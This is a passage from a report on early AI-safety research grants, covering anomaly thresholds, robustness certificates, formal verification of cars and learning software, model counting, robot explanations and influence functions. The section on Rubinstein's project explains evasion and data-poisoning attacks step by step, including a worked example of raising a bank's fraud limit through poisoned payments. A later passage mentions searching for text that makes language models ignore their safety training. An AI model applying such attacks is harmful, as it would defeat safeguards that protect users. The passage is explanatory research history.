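In the team's experiments, several detectors performed best with 500 to 2,000 examples and unexpectedly got worse with more. The theory explained the fast learning, but the team was still looking for the cause of the decline. The team also rebuilt its benchmark after reviewers criticised an earlier version and it became dissatisfied with its own analysis. The new version left out tests on which no method could beat random guessing. The isolation forest still came first, two methods based on support vector machines came last, and the others were about equally good.

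Using a score to raise an alarm requires a threshold, which is hard to set without examples of the unknown objects. In 2018, the team set one using an unlabelled sample of data from the system's actual use and an estimate of the share of unknown objects in that sample. This result is also described in Kumar's profile.

Suppose 10 percent of the objects in the sample are unknown, and at some threshold the alarm goes off for 5 percent of known objects and 14.4 percent of the whole sample. Known objects that set off the alarm make up 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percent of the sample. The other 9.9 percent are unknown objects, so the threshold catches 99 percent of them.

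The guarantee still holds if the estimated share is too high. If the developers had assumed 20 percent, they would have estimated from the same calculation that the threshold caught only 52 percent of unknown objects. They would then have lowered the threshold, which would catch more unknown objects but cause more false alarms. If they assumed too small a share, the alarm could miss more unknown objects than they intended.

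Dietterich said the method was the first with a theoretical guarantee for this task. The guarantee covers only objects like the unknown ones in the sample, so if a car's data came only from motorways, it would not cover the unknown objects the car might meet on a farm track. The method does not limit false alarms. If unknown objects look much like known ones, the threshold has to be so low that the alarm goes off most of the time.

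The system then has to do something safe. In an interview with Creighton (2018), published as *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, Dietterich said the safe response depends on the situation. A self-driving car might slow down and pull over, but braking hard is dangerous if the unfamiliar object is a patch of snow on an icy road. As a general rule, he suggested removing energy from the system.

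Dietterich later worked on two related ideas. The first, *outlier exposure*, trains a detector on a varied collection of unrelated examples in the hope that it will also recognise new kinds of anomaly. The second is a benchmark that tests classifiers on images with added noise, blur or bad weather. It is unclear whether the grant supported either.

### Preparing for the worst case

Ziebart wanted models to become less confident when they moved away from familiar data. His proposal on the Future of Life Institute page asked what the worst possible new data could be, given everything the model had already observed. This leads to a game between the model, which chooses its predictions P, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses the true labels:

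minimise over P, maximise over Q in Ξ: E[loss(P(· | x), y)]

Here x comes from the data the model is used on, and y from the opponent's rule Q. The opponent must choose Q from Ξ, the set of rules that match certain statistics of the training data. Ziebart studied *covariate shift*, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

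With the log loss, the best predictions have the form

P(y | x) ∝ exp( [p_train(x) / p_use(x)] · θ · f(x, y) )

where f describes the input and label, and θ contains the learned weights. The fraction compares how common an input was in training with how common it is in use. If the evidence would normally make the model 95 percent sure that an object is a person rather than a shadow, but such images are 10 times rarer in training than in use, its confidence falls to 57 percent. If the training data contained no such images at all, it would fall to 50 percent.

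This caution makes predictions worse when the old knowledge is still good. Suppose an ordinary model assigns 90 percent probability to each of its answers at night, while the cautious one always assigns 50 percent. If the ordinary model is right 90 percent of the time, its average log loss is 0.33, against 0.69 for the cautious model. If its accuracy falls to 50 percent, its loss rises to 1.20. In this example, the cautious model does better only if the ordinary model's accuracy falls below about 73 percent. The method protects against the worst case, but a developer with good reason to expect something milder would lose useful predictions by using it.

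Two listed papers came from the project. In one, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to predicting numbers under covariate shift. In the other, Fathony and colleagues applied worst-case reasoning to choosing among several categories.

The approach is also useful in *active learning*, where a model chooses which examples people should label. The chosen examples are not typical of the rest, so the selection itself causes covariate shift. In a talk titled *Avoiding the Pitfalls of Active Learning with Robust Predictors for Covariate Shift*, Anqi Liu of Ziebart's university said that standard active learning often does worse than labelling examples at random, and proposed the worst-case method as a remedy.

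In *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018), Ziebart told the Future of Life Institute that he believed the research could scale up to self-driving cars and public transport systems. His UIC page still lists adversarial prediction under covariate shift among his interests, so the work continued, but the listing does not show that anyone uses it in such systems.

### Attacks as optimization problems

Rubinstein studied real opponents, rather than an imaginary one like Ziebart's. His project treated attacks on learning systems as optimization problems that a program could solve automatically.

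In an *evasion* attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input. If L is the model's loss on an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the small change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with every part of δ between −ε and ε

The program repeatedly adjusts δ in the direction that increases the loss fastest and trims any part that has become too large. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight, adds the results, and calls the image a 7 if the total is positive. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, the attacker can lower the total by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, which is enough to turn a score of 3 negative.

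In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker adds examples P to the training data D:

maximise L_test(θ*), where θ* = the weights the model learns from D and P together

This is harder to solve because changing P also changes the trained model. For example, suppose a bank blocks any payment more than three times the average of the last 100. If the average is $50, the limit is $150. A thief who makes 10 payments of $149 in place of ordinary ones raises the average to about $60 and the limit to about $180. Another 10 payments, of $179 each, raise the limit to about $218.

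Rubinstein planned a tool that companies could run against their own systems. According to *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016), his group built a demonstration that altered a picture of one face until a recognition program mistook it for another. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists no release of the finished tool. Kumar reports Rubinstein's view that attackers have a natural advantage because they need to succeed at only one point, while defenders must succeed everywhere.

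Li's team trained a series of classifiers to detect altered images before a network acted on them. The classifiers examined the network's early layers for signs that an image was abnormal, and an attacker would have to fool all of them. Training the network itself to classify every altered image correctly would take an impractical number of examples, because there are far more ways to alter an image than there are normal images.

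*AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the detector caught 90 percent of the altered images while wrongly flagging fewer than 10 percent of normal ones. The profile also gives an "accuracy" above 96 percent, but this figure is the area under a curve. It means that, given one altered and one normal image chosen at random, the detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 96 percent of the time. For the kind of attack the team tested, replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 block repaired most of the images.

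These results are promising for a first year, but not good enough for use in a car. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a detector checking 10 camera images a second would raise nearly one false alarm a second. An attacker who knew about the detector could also add it to the optimization problem and look for images that fool both it and the network. The team planned to test new kinds of attack in its second year.

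### Guarantees against every small change

Defences against evasion often failed when someone invented a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang tried to end this cycle with a *certificate*, a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed.

In the simple 784-pixel model, no permitted attack can lower the score by more than 3.92, which certifies that an image with a score of 5 is safe. Neural networks are harder to certify because their units respond to a change in more complicated ways, and checking every combination of changes is impossible. Raghunathan and colleagues instead solved an easier problem, a *semidefinite relaxation*, in which the attacker has more freedom than a real one. If the network withstands this stronger attacker, it must also withstand the real one.

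In a small example, the problem is to choose three numbers a, b and c, each either +1 or −1, that make −(ab + bc + ca) as large as possible. Two of the numbers must be equal, so the best result is 1. The relaxation replaces the numbers with arrows of length 1 that can point in any direction, and each product with the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Arrows 120 degrees apart give 1.5. For larger problems of this kind, a computer can find the best arrows efficiently, while the original problem may be impractical to solve.

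The relaxed answer is a safe upper limit but can be too pessimistic. For example, a network that can withstand an attack of strength 1.2 would be safe from the real attacker, whose limit is 1, but would not receive a certificate.

The team also trained the network to improve its certificate. The resulting network had one hidden layer and came with a proof that no attack changing each pixel of an MNIST image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause more than 35 percent test error. The guarantee was weak for a task on which ordinary networks make very few mistakes when not under attack.

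Later that year, the same researchers published *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), which gave a tighter relaxation for networks with any number of layers. It produced meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained to suit it. Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that this kind of certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. The paper also explained why the certificate is usually too pessimistic for networks with multiple hidden layers, such as large modern networks, which have dozens of layers or more.

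Both 2018 papers continue the aims of Liang's project, but the Future of Life Institute's web list ends too early to show whether the grant funded them.

Certification has since become a competitive field. SFU TAI, a research group at Simon Fraser University, reports certificates for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, that guarantee correct answers on more than 30 percent of images under rotations of up to 30 degrees. This is impressive progress from small digits, but most images still have no guarantee. Rubinstein's group also moved into certification and argued in 2024 that certificates can help attackers construct better adversarial examples.

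As of 2025–2026, certified robustness still mainly guarantees performance against narrow, precisely defined changes to the input. It is hard to extend to a chatbot because nobody can write down every change to a request that should leave the answer the same. An attacker can rephrase the whole request or split it across several messages, and a proof about changing a few words would not cover either.

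### From a 2016 workshop to large models

Several grantees met at "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop on June 23, 2016, at a major machine learning conference in New York. Steinhardt, Dietterich and Liang organised it with Adrian Weller and MIRI's Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. Participants discussed classifiers that withstand attacks on their training and test data, agents that account for risk, and ways to guarantee that a learned policy meets a specification. They also discussed using a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Dietterich thought a research community was forming around these questions and doing excellent work.

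Red teams are now a normal part of testing large language models. Researchers also use optimization to search for text that makes a model ignore its safety training, which is evasion in Rubinstein's sense. Poisoning has become more worrying because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. But evasion and poisoning were established subjects before 2015, and many other groups worked on them, so their importance today is weak evidence of the effect of Rubinstein's grant.

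In a looser version of Steinhardt and Liang's idea, developers now sometimes ask a language model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability. But the answers all come from one model with the same misconceptions, so they can agree and still be wrong. Different models may share mistakes too, as Weller's police agents might. The 2016 paper is useful here mainly as a warning, because it makes explicit the assumption of independence on which these comparisons implicitly rely.

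Monitoring programs that flag suspicious requests or answers resemble Dietterich's and Li's detectors more closely. They also need a threshold, and developers rarely know what share of the cases a monitor receives are of a kind nobody anticipated. Dietterich's guarantee requires at least an upper bound on that share, and it is hard to see how developers could get one for a general-purpose language model.

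## Proofs and guarantees for AI software

Three other grants sought guarantees for the software that trains a neural network or the machine that acts on its answers, which a certificate for the network itself does not cover. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to work on machines that move, and Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to work on learning software. Both used *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program or model meets its specification, usually with software that checks the proof. Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, received $250,000 to find guarantees for calculations with probabilities.

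### Proving that a car will stop

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. Engineers call this combination a *hybrid system*. Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* describes both parts in one formula and has rules for proving facts about them. The bibliography of *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists a paper he published on the logic in 2008, so the logic predates the grant, which supported its further development.

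A car that is moving at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 5 metres per second squared, that is 400/10 = 40 metres. The car is safe from hitting a stationary obstacle as long as its stopping distance never exceeds its distance to the obstacle.

The controller also has to allow for the time between decisions. Suppose it decides every half second, and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the car accelerates until the next decision, it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, and then needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The controller can therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away.

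In Platzer's logic, this controller and its car look roughly like this:

car = ( ((?C; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0, t ≤ ε} )∗

- The symbol ∪ gives the controller a choice between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate b. The test ?C allows it to accelerate only if there is enough room, which in the example means 54.35 metres.
- The part in braces is the physics. The position x changes at rate v and the speed v at rate a, for at most ε seconds, and the car never rolls backwards.
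- The star repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

If the obstacle is at position o, the safety claim is

v²/(2b) ≤ o − x → [car] x ≤ o

where [car] means "after every possible run of the car". In words, a car that starts with enough room to stop will never pass the obstacle.

The proof shows that the inequality on the left remains true. While the car brakes, the stopping distance and the remaining distance both shrink at the rate v, so the first cannot overtake the second. This argument doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Before the car accelerates, the test checks that enough room will be left. The result covers every starting speed and every sequence of decisions.

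KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. It helps the user find a proof, and a small core of the program checks each step. It is the only software release listed on the Future of Life Institute page, which credits Platzer with "major contributions" to the prover. Platzer, Nathan Fulton and Stefan Mitsch gave a tutorial on it at a 2016 conference, and Platzer taught a course on the foundations of such systems that spring.

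The project's listed paper, by Fulton and Platzer, is about proofs that someone else can check. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, just as finding the factors of 8,051 takes more work than multiplying 83 by 97. Fulton and Platzer extended the logic with expressions that record the proof, so that a separate, simpler program could check the proof and users would not have to trust the software that found it. They presented the paper in January 2016, less than five months after the projects began, so they probably started the work before the grant.

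### Proofs for machines that learn

A fixed controller is easier to verify than one that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let the learner choose among the actions that the proof allows. A learning car 50 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second could brake but not accelerate, however much reward it predicted for arriving early. Like the Blocker in the Atari experiment, this filter blocks unsafe actions, but its rule comes from a proof instead of a neural network trained to imitate a person.

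The proof assumes that the physical model is right. On ice, the car in the example might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and would need 100 metres to stop. If it started braking 40 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 15.5 metres per second.

Fulton and Platzer therefore also had the system compare the car's actual motion with the model. After half a second of braking, the car should have slowed to 17.5 metres per second, but on ice it would still be going at 19. Once the system detects a mismatch, it lets the learner try actions that weren't proven safe. This is reasonable because the proof assumes dry roads, so it gives no reason to prefer the proven actions on ice. But the guarantee no longer applies, and by then the car may be too close to avoid a crash.

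Their follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with several possible models. The system takes only actions that are safe under every model it has not yet ruled out. If the road might be either dry or icy, the car keeps 100 metres away from the obstacle. It can then brake briefly, and if its speed drops by 2.5 metres per second in half a second, it rules out ice and can safely go closer. The guarantee requires at least one of the models to be accurate. If the car could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 200 metres to stop, but 100 metres would be safe under both models.

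The Future of Life Institute's web page ends too early to list either paper. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) cites both, but a citation alone does not show that it used them.

Research on this approach continues in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which concerns *shields*, programs that override a learner's unsafe choices. In the car example, a single proof could cover every possible braking rate. The shield could allow more of the learner's choices as measurements narrowed the range of rates, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of those measurements.

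The logic has also been applied outside machine learning. The 2019 overview cites a study of a new collision avoidance system for aircraft, and the 2025 paper cites one of train controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion. These studies are good evidence that the research programme has lasted, but Platzer is an author of both, so they are weaker evidence that people outside it have adopted the logic.

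### Learning software with a proof

Aiken's project addressed a different source of failure, mistakes in the learning software itself. His proposal on the Future of Life Institute's page pointed out that AI systems often seem to work fairly well despite such mistakes, which makes the mistakes hard to find by testing. He planned to write several standard inference algorithms, which update beliefs based on observations, and prove each one correct. The proofs would become part of the software, and programmers would maintain them along with the code.

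A small example shows how an error can stay hidden. Suppose a program draws a random number z with average θ and variance 1, and adjusts θ to make z² small on average. The average of z² is θ² + 1, so its *gradient*, the rate at which it changes with θ, is 2θ. The program can estimate the gradient from each draw as 2z. If θ is 3, draws of 2.1 and 3.9 give estimates of 4.2 and 7.8, which average to the correct value of 6. If the programmer forgets the 2, the estimates average 3 instead. The program still improves, but more slowly, so the programmer may blame the data.

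In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) ruled out this kind of error in a system called Certigrad. They proved that its estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that they are right on average:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is a network of calculations, some of them random, and X contains the values they produce. The function bprop computes Certigrad's estimate of the gradient with respect to θ, and ∇ is the true gradient.

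Selsam and colleagues wrote the program, the theorem and the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Their demonstration uses the function log(1 + eˣ). A programmer wrongly gives its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this. Lean simplifies the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false except when x = 0. The right-hand side is the correct formula, so the failed proof also tells the programmer how to fix the code. In Certigrad itself, the proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stored intermediate results for reuse.

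The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The team took standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals as given. One false assumption can be enough to prove anything. If x/x = 1 even when x is 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = 0/0 = 1. Their first draft left out some conditions of this kind. They later added them, which did not require any changes to the program.
- The proof uses numbers with infinite precision, but a computer has to round them.
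- An outside library called Eigen does the matrix calculations, and the team did not verify it.
- The network of calculations has to meet certain conditions, such as having the necessary gradients. A separate program proved this for the model the team tested.

The proof did not make Certigrad much slower. When the team trained a small neural network on the MNIST digits using two processor cores, the error fell as quickly as with TensorFlow, Google's standard software, and each pass through the data took 7 percent longer. The proof guarantees that the estimates are right on average, but they could still vary so much that training fails. The proof also does not show that the trained model is accurate or safe.

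The paper acknowledges Future of Life Institute grant 2016-158712 but does not mention Aiken. His project is the most likely source because the paper's aim closely matches his proposal and all three authors were at Stanford, though one of them, Percy Liang, had his own FLI grant. Certigrad verifies the calculation of gradients, not the set of inference algorithms that Aiken had planned.

Developers of large models do not appear to verify their training software in this way. They run it on thousands of specialised chips and change it often, so proofs would be hard to maintain. Selsam and colleagues argued that developers could get many of the benefits by proving only some properties, since they had removed all the errors from Certigrad long before they finished its proof. Lean has become much more popular since 2017, mainly among mathematicians, but it existed before Certigrad, so its success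 is not evidence of the grant's influence.

### Counting solutions without listing them

A self-driving car may need to estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross the road. If it treats every scenario as equally likely, the probability is the number of scenarios in which she crosses divided by the total number. But 100 yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, far too many to list. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, and fast approximations usually come with no guarantee of accuracy. Ermon proposed combining speed with "certificates" of accuracy.

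His main method estimates the number of solutions by removing them at random. A *parity constraint* requires that an even (or odd) number of the variables in a chosen subset equal 1. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, so if there are 1,000 at first, about 31 remain on average after five constraints and about one after ten. The program only needs a solver to check whether any solutions are left. It repeats this check with new random constraints, and adds more constraints until most trials leave no solutions. If solutions usually remain after m constraints but not after m + 1, the program estimates that there were about 2ᵐ to begin with. *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs* (Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos, 2017) traces the idea to earlier work by Valiant and Vazirani.

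The standard version includes each variable in each constraint with probability one half. These long constraints give an estimate within a factor of 16 of the truth, with any probability below 1 that the user chooses. But they are hard to solve, because the solver can't infer anything from a constraint until it has set all but one of its variables, which means setting 499 variables for a constraint of 500 but only two for a constraint of three.

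Short constraints are less reliable because they tend to keep or remove similar solutions together. Suppose two solutions differ in one variable. A long constraint includes that variable half the time, so the chance that 10 constraints all fail to distinguish the two solutions is 0.1 percent. If each constraint includes the variable only 3 percent of the time, the chance is 74 percent. The average number of remaining solutions is still right, but many trials leave none and a few leave a large group.

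*Low-density Parity Constraints for Hashing-Based Discrete Integration* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2014) had proposed shorter constraints before the grant. The open question was how short they could be. Bart Selman, one of the paper's co-authors, later had his own FLI grant.

*Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015) established how long the constraints must be in the hardest case, where the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n. A length proportional to log n is both necessary and sufficient. Doubling the number of variables doubles the length of a standard constraint but adds only a fixed amount to a short one.

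To see why shorter constraints fail, suppose 100 of a problem's 1,000 variables can vary freely and the rest are fixed. The problem then has 2¹⁰⁰ solutions. If each constraint includes each variable with probability 3 percent, about 5 percent of constraints will contain none of the 100. Such a constraint is equally likely to keep every solution or remove them all. By the time the program has added 30 constraints, most trials will include one that removes everything, so the program will report fewer than 2³⁰ solutions.

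Very short constraints can still provide a lower bound. If some solution survives m constraints in a share p of trials, there must be at least p × 2ᵐ solutions (apart from sampling error), because the average number of survivors cannot be less than p. Zhao and colleagues also proved the first useful upper bounds for constraints of any length. These are the results for three of their test problems:

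| Problem | True number of solutions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Langford" number puzzle | about 10⁵ | 7 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Benchmark "ls8" | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁸⁷ |
| Finches in the Galápagos | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |

The finch problem is to count the ways to distribute 12 species over 17 sites when the number of sites for each species and the number of species at each site are fixed. Its lower bound is within a factor of eight of the true count, even though each constraint included only 3 percent of the variables. The upper bounds were much looser unless the constraints were long, as they were for the number puzzle's upper bound. An upper bound of 10⁸⁷ for a number near 10¹¹ is correct but of little practical use. However, a leading program that used long constraints ran out of time on five of the team's seven standard benchmarks, including ls8.

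This paper is on FLI's list and acknowledges the grant. It appeared in December 2015, three months after the projects began, and continued the 2014 work, so Ermon's team might well have written it without the grant.

### Better approximations from random constraints

Another listed paper, *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections* (Hsu, Achim and Ermon, 2015), uses the same constraints to improve *mean field*, an approximation that is fast but sometimes very inaccurate because it treats all the variables as independent.

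For example, suppose there are 50 pairs of switches and the two switches in each pair always match, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations. A mean-field approximation treats the switches as independent. It can't allow a switch to vary without also allowing a mismatch, so it can describe only one combination and gives a lower bound of 1. If 50 random constraints leave one combination, mean field describes it exactly, and multiplying that count of 1 by 2⁵⁰ gives the right total.

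In general, the total may give some combinations more weight than others. Hsu and colleagues proved that, with the right number of constraints and enough trials, their estimate of the true total Z for n variables very probably lies between Z/(32(n + 1)) and 4Z. With 100 variables, the estimate could be more than 3,000 times too small, but ordinary mean field has no limit on its error.

The lower end of the guarantee holds only if the algorithm finds the best possible mean-field approximation. The algorithm can stop at a local optimum instead and cannot detect when this happens, so the result can be much too low without any warning. This falls short of the certificates Ermon had proposed. In experiments on large grids of interacting variables, the new lower bounds were still hundreds of orders of magnitude better than those from mean field.

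A third listed paper, *Beyond Parity Constraints* by Achim, Sabharwal and Ermon (2016), gives a general way to analyse random constraints and introduces two new kinds.

In *On the Sparsity of XORs in Approximate Model Counting* (2020), Agrawal, Bhavishya and Meel presented what they believed was the most efficient counter that used short constraints. It was up to 100 times faster than its predecessor, but still slower than ApproxMC3, which uses long constraints. They concluded that nobody yet knew whether short constraints could combine speed with strong guarantees. They called the theoretical result of Zhao and colleagues, which another team also reached, significant. That result clearly influenced this research, but by 2020 it had not brought the practical advantage that Zhao and colleagues hoped for.

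### Who writes the specification?

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the first question. A common objection to formal verification, that nobody can write down what "safe" means, concerns the second.

In Platzer's car example, a car that never moves satisfies the safety formula, and so does one that brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. Differential dynamic logic can also express that a car is able to reach its destination, and engineers can add other requirements, but someone has to think of each one first.

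Engineers can reply that a partial specification is still worth proving. Avoiding obstacles is only one part of safe driving, but no car is safe without it. Attempting a proof also forces people to state their assumptions. The car's proof fails until someone specifies how long the controller can take to react. Selsam and colleagues found missing conditions in their specification only when they tried to prove it.

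This reply is convincing for distances, gradients and numbers of solutions, which have exact definitions. It is much weaker for the honesty of a language model's answers, because nobody has a formula for honesty. Developers could train a second model to recognise honesty and prove something about its scores, but the proof would not correct any mistakes in those scores.

Formal verification may be more useful for the simpler software that limits what an AI system can do. "The system cannot change files outside this folder" is an exact requirement, and a program that enforces it can be much smaller than the model it restrains. Carey's suggestion of a small, verified shutdown module follows the same reasoning. The proof would still have to cover every route by which the system could reach the files, including faults in the operating system or hardware.

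## Systems that explain their behaviour

People may still want a machine to explain what it did when nobody can write an exact specification for it. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, received $200,000 to build robots that explain their actions. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received the same amount for planning software that avoids harm, and later worked on models that people can understand. Percy Liang's grant appears to have supported a method for tracing a model's prediction back to its training data.

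These projects used "explanation" to mean different things. A system can describe what it did or point to the parts of its input that mattered. Researchers can also identify the training examples that shaped its answer or study the calculations inside the model. Success at one of these tasks may not help with the others.

### A robot that describes its route

Veloso's group ran CoBot, a mobile robot that escorted visitors and carried objects around the university's buildings. In slides for the Future of Life Institute, Veloso (2017) listed questions people might ask such a robot, including "Which path did you take?" and "Why are you late?" The robot kept detailed logs, but only researchers could make sense of them.

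A listed output of the project, *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016), introduced a program that turns a route into plain English. The user can adjust three settings:

- *Abstraction* sets the vocabulary. Its four levels run from map coordinates, through distances and angles, to simple left and right turns, and finally to named rooms and corridors.
- *Locality* sets the scope, which can be the whole route, one region such as a floor, or the area around a landmark.
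- *Specificity* sets the amount of detail, from one general statement to an account of every stretch.

The program labels the route with names from an annotated map and discards whatever lies outside the chosen area. It then divides the rest into segments and fills in a sentence template for each one. Here is one trip at two settings, with the robot's accounts paraphrased:

| Settings | The robot's account |
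|---|---|
| Named places, whole route, every stretch | It left office 3201, followed the 3200 corridor, rode the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed a bridge, passed the kitchen, followed the 7400 corridor and arrived at office 7416. |
| Distances and times, seventh floor only, general statement | It covered 56.18 metres on the seventh floor in 75 seconds. |

The team tried all 36 combinations of settings on 24 routes. Detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and general statements averaged between 10 and 18. The settings therefore work as intended, but the team did not test whether the accounts helped anyone. The team also generated the accounts from the planned routes. If a crowd had blocked the corridor for five minutes, the account would have described the robot's path without explaining why it was late.

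Most visitors would not know to ask for "level 2 abstraction". The project's other listed paper, *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (Perera and colleagues, 2016), studied how people ask for different descriptions and used the results to map their requests to settings. For example, someone who asks "How far did we go on this floor?" needs the settings in the second row of the table.

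*Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a master's thesis by one of Veloso's students, distinguishes descriptions from explanations. "I came by Fifth Avenue" is a description, which becomes an explanation if the robot adds that this was the shortest way.

Selvaraj tried to explain the decisions of a neural network that used a camera image to recognise which floor CoBot had reached by elevator. He used existing techniques to find the parts of the image that most influenced the network's decision, and a separate object detector to name the objects in them. If the most important part contained a chair, the robot could report that it had recognised the floor by the chair. This explanation could be wrong, because the network might have responded to something else in that part of the image, such as the colour of the carpet behind the chair.

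The Future of Life Institute lists the first route paper as a result of the round, but the paper's acknowledgements mention only a US Defense Department contract, so the grant's contribution is unclear. The thesis does not mention the institute and is best classed as follow-on work. *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, including Veloso) is also best classed as follow-on work. It extended verbalization to a humanoid robot's kitchen tasks.

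More recently, *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) used a large language model to narrate a robot's experience from its sensor data. The researchers reported that this made recovery from failures more efficient, which is a more useful test than counting words. The system shares Veloso's aim, but it may not build on her work. Unlike a template filled in only from the robot's data, a language model can also produce descriptions of events that never happened.

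### From harmless planners to intelligible models

Weld's proposal on the Future of Life Institute page concerned planning algorithms, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Such a program does not avoid harms that its goal leaves out, so a cleaning robot might knock over a vase. Weld wanted planning programs that would never "knowingly violate" social norms. Even if he had succeeded, a program could have avoided only the harms that its model of the world predicted.

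The institute's page lists no such planner. Its only entry for Weld is an opinion article on the technology news site GeekWire, "The real threat of artificial intelligence". The clearest research product is a 2019 article on a different subject, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, which acknowledges the institute's funding. In it, Weld and Gagan Bansal argued that people need to understand AI systems to control them. They recommended models simple enough to inspect where possible. Where that wasn't possible, they suggested explaining a complicated model through a simpler approximation, which users could question further.

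One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, such as age. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might send them home. A doctor can see the mistake when the model shows asthma's contribution on its own, whereas it could go unnoticed in a deep network.

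This is a sensible way to catch harmful decisions, but it relies on a person to notice them. The planner in Weld's proposal was supposed to avoid harm by itself.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

The asthma mistake came from the training data, and in a complicated model it can be hard to find the examples responsible. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. They could delete the example and retrain the model, but testing 50,000 examples this way would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the change from the finished model. The paper acknowledges a Future of Life Research Award and a Microsoft fellowship, so it counts as an acknowledged output.

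Suppose a model has trained on n examples and reached the parameters θ̂, and L(z, θ̂) is its loss (its error) on an example z. Removing z changes the loss on a test case by roughly

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Reading from right to left:

- The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a movement, which is larger in directions where the rest of the data offers little resistance.
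- The gradient ∇L(z_test, θ̂) converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

For example, suppose a delivery company's model has one parameter, θ, which is the time it predicts for every trip, and a loss of ½(actual time − θ)². If 100 past trips averaged 16 minutes, then θ̂ = 16. One of them took 56 minutes, so its gradient is 16 − 56 = −40, and H is 1. Removing that trip should change θ by −40/100, to 15.6. The actual average of the other 99 trips is 15.596.

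For a new trip that takes 20 minutes, the gradient is 16 − 20 = −4. The formula predicts that removing the slow trip would raise the loss by (−4) × (−40) / 100 = 1.6, and the real increase is 1.7. The slow trip therefore improves this prediction, although it makes predictions for 12-minute trips worse.

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoided writing it out. For each test case, they approximated H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once, using a series of quick calculations that each multiply the Hessian by a vector. For each training example, they then needed only its gradient and the dot product of that gradient with the stored result.

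They checked the estimates by retraining the models. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the real changes for the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimated and real changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

### Finding bad data, and making it

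In the most persuasive demonstration, Koh and Liang took hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children. Three of the four children left had returned to hospital soon after discharge. A model trained on this data made many mistakes when predicting whether other children would return. Inspecting its parameters did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang measured how much each patient in the training data influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient.

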